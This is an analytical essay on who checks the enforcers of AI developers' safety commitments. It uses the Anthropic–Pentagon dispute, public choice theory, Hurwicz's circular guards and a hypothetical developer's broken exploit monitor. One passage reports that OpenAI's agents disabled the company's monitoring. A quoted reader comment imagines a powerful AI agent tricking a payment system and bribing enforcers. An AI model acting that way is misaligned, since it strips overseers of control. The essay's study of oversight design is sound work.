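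The excerpts bar OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons altogether. Anthropic's ban had no such condition. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy, but it still wrote the policy that defines the limit.

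The two companies ended up closer together on surveillance. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract within days to forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The word "intentional" still leaves room for an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else, which was one of Amodei's concerns.

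OpenAI also kept technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud, use its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI argued that this made its limits stronger than Anthropic's, which depended on the contract alone. In an internal memo that became public in March, Amodei called the safety layer OpenAI had described "safety theater". The public can't tell who is right without seeing the full contract and some evidence of how the filters work.

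OpenAI's controls make the government's case harder to accept. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation, though Anthropic had no means of reaching a deployed model. Yet days earlier the Pentagon had made a deal with OpenAI, which said it would keep its filters running. A sincere official could reply that he had less reason to expect interference from OpenAI because it had accepted the principle of lawful use. But that reply makes the dispute more about who has the final say than about a technical danger.

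### What the dispute did to the value of a limit

The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but on both accounts it acted because of a limit Anthropic had published. Lin thinks the government punished Anthropic for defending the limit in public, while Katsas thinks it excluded Anthropic for refusing to give the limit up. So the prediction that officials will press developers to drop inconvenient limits is correct in this case, whether Hegseth wanted to protect soldiers or his own authority.

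Other developers can compare the financial cost of breaking their published limits with the cost of keeping them. Breaking a safety framework in California carries a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Keeping two limits that the Pentagon disliked threatened to cost Anthropic at least 2,000 times as much. These cases involve different authorities and different limits, but companies would still notice the difference in cost. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

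Anthropic kept both bans despite the pressure. In April it told the government about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company they had called a threat. The district court's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. A government that depends on an industry may be lenient with it, as California sometimes has been, but that dependence can also help a developer keep a limit the government wants it to abandon.

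The case also supports Buchanan and Tullock's worry about decisions that need only a few people's agreement. The 2010 statute requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, consider milder measures and explain his decision to Congress before he excludes a supplier. These steps take time and make it harder for one person to act on a grudge. Hegseth announced his decision first, and the paperwork followed within days. The California court treated the missing steps as serious. The D.C. Circuit, applying the other statute, excused the lack of advance notice as harmless, which makes it easier for the next secretary to act without notice.

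### When the public wins anyway

Critics of public choice point out that large, scattered groups win more often than Olson predicted. In the 1960s, four companies made nearly all American cars, and almost everyone else in the country had a small stake in making them safer. In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 with no votes against it.

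In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for cases in which an activist, journalist or politician organises on behalf of people who would never organise themselves, often after a scandal, and earns fame or votes in return. Scott Wiener and Rob Bonta fit this description, with the Hugging Face attack as the scandal. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is also hard to explain if concentrated money usually wins.

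The later history of airline regulation, Stigler's own example, is evidence against his theory. In 1978, Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over who could start an airline, although most of the large airlines had opposed the change. The board closed at the end of 1984. If the airlines had simply acquired their regulator, as Stigler argued, they should have been able to keep it.

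*Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), by Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, argues that theorists often explain an awkward result afterwards by adding a new kind of self-interest. In California, public choice theory can attribute Bonta's suit against OpenAI to his ambition, but it would have pointed to the tax revenue if he hadn't sued. A theory that fits both outcomes doesn't help anyone predict what he will do next. It is more useful for designing institutions, because designers need to know what a selfish official could get away with.

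Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), propose a stricter test under which people who allege capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to bring this about. By that standard, the weakening of SB 53 is suspicious, but capture is unproven. The industry lobbied and the penalties fell, but nobody has shown that the stronger version would have passed without the lobbying, or that the governor would have signed it.

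In the well-known case of thalidomide, a regulator resisted pressure from a company. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug as a sedative. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge of the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company contacted her and her superiors about fifty times. She was still refusing to approve the drug in November 1961, when doctors in West Germany linked it to severe birth defects.

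Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials cared a great deal about their scientific reputation, which gave them a selfish reason to resist the industry. Kelsey also had a legal advantage that California's attorney general lacks. Richardson-Merrell couldn't sell thalidomide while her questions were unanswered, whereas Larch can release its model on 1 June even if no official has asked about the monitor.

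## Who checks the enforcers?

If a Larch engineer warned the attorney general in mid-May that the exploit monitor doesn't work, the attorney general might do nothing. He may be busy, reluctant to upset a large taxpayer, or hoping for a job in the industry. Someone would then have to check him, but that person might have similar reasons to stay quiet. The custodian problem is that every enforcer needs someone to keep them honest, which seems to require an endless chain of enforcers.

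### From Plato to a Nobel lecture

People usually put this problem in the words of the Roman poet Juvenal, "quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("who will guard the guards themselves?"). The line comes from his sixth satire, which is about marriage rather than government. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and put her under guard, and the reply is that she will start with the guards. The joke is misogynistic, but it identifies the main danger, which is that the person under guard wins over the guard and both then have a reason to keep quiet.

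Some 500 years earlier, Plato had been more hopeful. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians who rule his ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. But Plato also wanted the city to train its guardians from childhood and forbid them private property, much as some people now want to bar AI auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit.

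The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), treats the question as a problem in game theory. Lawmakers have in mind a game in which players choose only among legal moves, but in what Hurwicz calls the "true game", players can also cheat. In May, Larch can legally wait for the monitor or openly amend its framework, but it can also release the model anyway and lie about the monitor. The attorney general can cheat too, for example by dropping a case in return for a favour. Hurwicz counts enforcement as successful when some legal move is more attractive than cheating.

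The regress can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. People reliably keep a rule only if a reliable enforcer makes them.
2. An enforcer is reliable only if another reliable enforcer checks him.
3. Checking never runs in a circle, so nobody checks the people who check him, even indirectly.
4. The number of enforcers is finite.

It follows that nobody reliably keeps any rule, because each enforcer needs a new enforcer to check him, and eventually there are none left. But people do keep many rules, as Hurwicz points out, so at least one premise is false, and it can't be the fourth.

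Hurwicz's examples of physical enforcement count against the first premise. Spikes at a parking lot's exit puncture the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way, even with no guard present. Larch could similarly build software that blocks a model's release until the monitor passes a test, but its own engineers could switch that software off.

Glaucon denied the second premise, and Hurwicz partly agreed. Hurwicz called people "intervenors" if they are honest without supervision and have enough power or standing to correct others, such as a conscientious judge. Frances Kelsey, who held up the approval of thalidomide, fits the description. Hurwicz thought that intervenors exist but are rare, and that well-run societies try to put them in high office.

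He also thought selfish people could check the enforcers. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials then ran a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials may have cared only about promotion and avoiding blame, but the corruption still stopped. Voters can similarly remove an official who protects a corrupt agency. They don't need to be virtuous to do this, since bad enforcement harms them, but they do need to know it is happening.

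### Why can't the most powerful party bind itself?

The most powerful enforcer is the hardest to check. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Daron Acemoglu (2003) asked why rulers and their subjects don't bargain their way to policies that leave everyone better off, as the rancher and the farmer do in Coase's example. He answered that nobody can enforce a bargain against whoever holds the power to enforce bargains.

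Suppose a ruler who seizes every crop he finds collects 20 a year, because farmers plant little. If he took only 40%, they would plant enough to harvest 200, and he would collect 80. Both sides would gain, but once the 200 is in the barns, he can take all of it and no court can stop him. The farmers expect this and go on planting little. They can't buy him out either. If they promised him a pension of 90 a year to give up power, he couldn't make them pay it once he had given up his army.

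*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory bargaining experiment in which players achieved better results for the group when they had more ways to make binding commitments. This was true even when only one side could bind itself, or when someone had to give up power to make a commitment possible.

Like a ruler, Larch writes, interprets and amends the rules in its own framework. A promise not to change a rule doesn't bind Larch if it can change the promise too. The veto held by Anthropic's trust has the same weakness.

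But Larch, unlike the ruler, has a government above it. It could sign a contract with the hospital or give an outside body an irrevocable veto over amendments, and a court would enforce either. A developer that says it can't bind itself usually means that doing so would cost too much. That may be true, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause pledge, but it is a different problem from Acemoglu's. A customer or legislator could offer to share the cost.

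Acemoglu's problem applies more directly to governments. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans and later opposed them, but a California court blocked part of the Pentagon's response. The government therefore isn't a single ruler whom nobody can restrain. Dividing power in this way, so that no one holds all of it, is also the usual solution to Acemoglu's problem.

### Checking in a circle

Hurwicz described a simple way to avoid an endless chain of guards, which is to drop the premise that checking never runs in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

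For Larch, guard 1 could be an auditor, guard 2 the attorney general and guard 3 a watchdog group. The auditor checks the monitor. The attorney general can punish an auditor who lies, and the watchdog can embarrass an attorney general who does nothing. The auditor has seen the evidence, so it can expose a watchdog that makes false accusations.

In the next example, any of the three outside parties could expose Larch. Larch gains $40 million by releasing without the monitor and loses $60 million if anyone exposes it. Each party has a 40% chance of noticing, independently of the others. Exposing Larch is worth $15 million to each of them, in new clients, votes or donations, so Larch must offer each at least that much to stay silent.

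| Outside parties | Chance that at least one notices | Larch's expected loss if it silences nobody | Cost of silencing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | $24 million | $15 million |
| Two | 64% | $38.4 million | $30 million |
| Three | 78.4% | $47 million | $45 million |

With one or two parties, Larch can still profit from the breach. With three, it loses money whether it silences them all or takes its chances. Silencing only some of them is worse still. If Larch pays one party $15 million, the other two leave it with an expected loss of $38.4 million, for a total of $53.4 million. Paying two of them brings the total to $54 million. (Larch wouldn't need to hand over cash. It could offer the auditor another contract, the official a job and the group a large donation.)

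The result depends heavily on the three parties checking independently. If they all rely on the same report from Larch, and it leaves out the broken monitor, the second and third would notice the problem only when the first did. The chance that anyone notices would stay at 40%, and Larch would release on 1 June. Parties may also relax because they expect the others to look. If that halves each one's chance of noticing to 20%, the three together have a 49% chance, which is lower than two careful parties would have.

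All the enforcers in a circle can also fail at once. Hurwicz noted that someone who normally obeys the law may see no advantage in it when everyone else is cheating. In his bribery example, each level had a reason to protect the level below because it took a share of the bribes. The sting worked because the senior officials stood to gain more from ending the scheme than from joining it. At least one party in the circle should therefore have an income that Larch can't affect.

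### What changed in England after 1688?

The best-known historical case of a ruler becoming able to bind himself comes from England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but then refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. They didn't get their money back until 1628, three years after his death.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why wanting to borrow again didn't make a king honor his loans. A king who might lose a war and his throne cares little about the terms of a loan in ten years. In the earlier game between Larch and Alder, this is a fall in δ, the value placed on future profit. A developer that is running out of money, or thinks the next model will decide the race, may care just as little about its reputation.

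In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William III and Mary II. North and Weingast argue that the settlement that followed stopped the Crown from changing its promises alone. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit royal spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The threat of removal was believable because two kings had lost their thrones in forty years. William also gained, because Parliament voted him enough tax revenue to fight France.

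North and Weingast think Parliament didn't become the new tyrant because it also needed the cooperation of others. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts could rule against both. In this sense, the three checked one another, and Parliament was not in overall control.

Lenders seem to have noticed the change. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

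Later historians dispute this account. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and rose and fell with political instability. They also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions across Europe mattered as well as England's constitution.

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but argue that the settlement contained few new rules. A law from the reign of Edward III already called for a parliament every year. In 1641 Parliament had abolished the royal courts that enforced the king's proclamations, and in 1644 it had set up a committee to examine the government's accounts. In their view, the change after 1688 was that Parliament could make the king obey laws he had previously evaded.

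Gary Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, traces much of that power to expiry dates. James II had received most of his taxes for life. Parliament gave William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year, so he always had a reason to keep it satisfied. Cox measured the strength of the threat as

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could let lapse, n is the number of years until it lapsed, P is the king's permanent revenue and r is the rate at which he discounted the future. With r at 10%, the threat was worth about 7% of James's income and 69% of William's. Cox argues that Parliament's audits would have been wasted without this threat, since finding out that a king has misspent money is useless if nobody can make him suffer for it.

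American regulators have little leverage of this kind over AI developers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but they had only one chance to use that power. An approval that expired would give regulators repeated chances. If Larch needed permission every six months to keep selling its models, a breach on 1 June would put its next renewal at risk. Larch has sales of $2 billion a year, so losing one month's sales would cost it about $167 million, over four times its gain from the early release.

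This power would also be easy to abuse. An official who could withhold a renewal for any reason could demand that Larch drop a limit he disliked, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. He would therefore need to give written reasons early enough for a court to review them before the old approval ran out.

### Can a watchdog group check the regulator?

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different arrangement in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and an article, *Tripartism*. They began by arguing that an official and a company who deal with each other for years can build trust and solve problems without going to court, but that this closeness also makes it easier for the company to win the official over. A government can prevent this by rotating officials or limiting their discretion, but it then loses the benefits of cooperation.

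Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the official in place and let a public-interest group watch him. The group would see all the information he saw, take part in his negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue under the statute, so it could bring the case itself if he was too lenient. To keep the group honest, Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place.

American water law offers a partial model. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories must measure what they discharge and file reports that anyone can read. After giving 60 days' notice, a citizen can sue a factory that exceeds its permit, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. In 1992 the environmental group Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which had repeatedly put too much mercury into a river in South Carolina. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it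 first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period.

A federal judge found that the state hadn't pursued the case diligently, so the group's own suit could continue. He later ordered Laidlaw to pay $405,800. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled that the group had the right to sue because its members had stopped using the river out of reasonable concern about the pollution. The group could expose both the company and the state because it had the discharge figures and didn't need the state's permission to go to court.

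A watchdog group can have its own interests, however. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. An AI watchdog might depend on donors who favour a rival developer, or might prefer a public scandal to a problem fixed quietly. Competition among several groups makes it less likely that all of them will be lenient with Larch, but it may reward the group that makes the loudest accusations.

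This objection is a reason to let groups bring a case but not decide it. In the Laidlaw case, a judge set the penalty, and the money went to the US Treasury. The group that sued could recover its legal costs but couldn't profit from the penalty. A similar rule for AI would remove some of the incentive to bring weak cases against rich developers.

### Could AI systems audit the officials?

Krier's plan would have AI agents settle most disputes through private deals, but it still needs a state for two things. Courts must enforce the contract if a company refuses to make a payment its agent promised. Krier also wants the state to prohibit actions that could cause a catastrophe, because bargaining can't stop someone who intends to release a pathogen. If Larch's monitor guards against attacks on that scale, it would be part of what Krier leaves to government.

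This brings back Acemoglu's problem, and Krier proposes automating much of the work of watching officials. AI systems would audit public spending, look for patterns that suggest corruption and track whether an industry was capturing its regulator. He also thinks recording deals publicly would make it harder for officials to take bribes or seize property unnoticed.

Parts of this would be easy to try. A program could compare each new version of a developer's framework with the last and publish every change within minutes. Another could list each incident report a state office received and count the days until the office responded, without revealing the contents. Either could catch an official who had forgotten about a case. But someone would have to give the programs complete records, and an official who wanted to hide a warning could leave it out.

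A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay raises the harder objection that someone with a more powerful AI agent could trick the payment system and, when regulators came for him, bribe the enforcer he was dealing with. The reader adds that AI agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do, so having the best one could be a very large advantage.

The objection is especially serious when the developer is the party under investigation, because Larch would probably have better models than the state. The state might even have to buy its auditing system from Larch or Alder. An automated auditor also needs checks of its own, since OpenAI's agents were able to disable the company's monitoring. One precaution would be to run systems from two competing suppliers and have people investigate whenever the systems disagreed, though this wouldn't catch problems that both systems missed.

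Another reader of the essay argued that societies need institutions of every size, not only individuals and a state. Auditors, professional bodies, newspapers and watchdog groups are such institutions, and the circle depends on them.

### Who could expose whom?

The table shows the possible checks on developers and their enforcers in the United States in December 2026, and the main obstacle to each.

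| Who could expose | Whom | With what information | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's engineer | Management | Test results and internal messages | Legal protection is narrow and may not cover going to the press |
| An assessor inside the company | Management | Internal records | The company decides how much access to give |
| A second auditor | The first auditor | Repeated tests | Developers don't yet have regular compliance audits to repeat |
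| The attorney general | A developer or an auditor | Documents he demands by subpoena | He must first suspect something |
| A watchdog group | A developer | Published frameworks and model reports | It can't see incident reports or sue under SB 53 |
| An auditor | A watchdog group | Evidence that an accusation is false | Confidentiality agreements |
| A developer | An official who abuses his power | Its own dealings with him | Fear of retaliation |
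| Voters, journalists or legislators | An official who does nothing | The warnings he received | They can't see the warnings |

Most of these checks are weak, and the last is almost missing. When an official goes too far, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic, the target has evidence and a reason to sue. No one is in that position when an official ignores a warning about Larch, because Larch is pleased and the hospital that will suffer from the attack doesn't know there was a warning. Courts seldom help, since the US Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. State prosecutors also have wide discretion.

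In Larch's case, no one outside management except the engineer and the attorney general's staff would know that the attorney general had received a warning. His yearly summary of such reports will leave out identifying details, so voters could learn from it that he had received 40 reports, but not that one concerned a model due for release in two weeks.

Other enforcers can partly fill the gap. If the engineer also wrote to the EU's AI Office and it acted, Californians could ask why their own attorney general hadn't. Florida sued OpenAI more than five months before California did, though over different conduct. This is an argument against a federal law that leaves only one regulator in charge, because the public would have no other enforcer to compare it with.

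A more direct remedy would be to send each serious warning to a second recipient, such as a legislative committee or a watchdog group that the state had approved and bound to secrecy. If the attorney general didn't act within a set time, the group could go to court. Under a 60-day rule like the one for water pollution, a group warned on 15 May couldn't sue until 14 July, six weeks after the release. With a 14-day rule, it could ask a judge on 29 May, before the release, to hold the model back.

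That would leave the judge three days to decide whether the monitor worked, and a mistaken order could cost Larch a month's sales. The group might also leak weaknesses in the monitor, helping the criminals it was meant to stop. Both dangers would be smaller if Larch already had an independent auditor with the right to speak to the court. The auditor could tell the judge how many test attacks the monitor had missed, and a group that expected this would have less reason to sue over a rumour.
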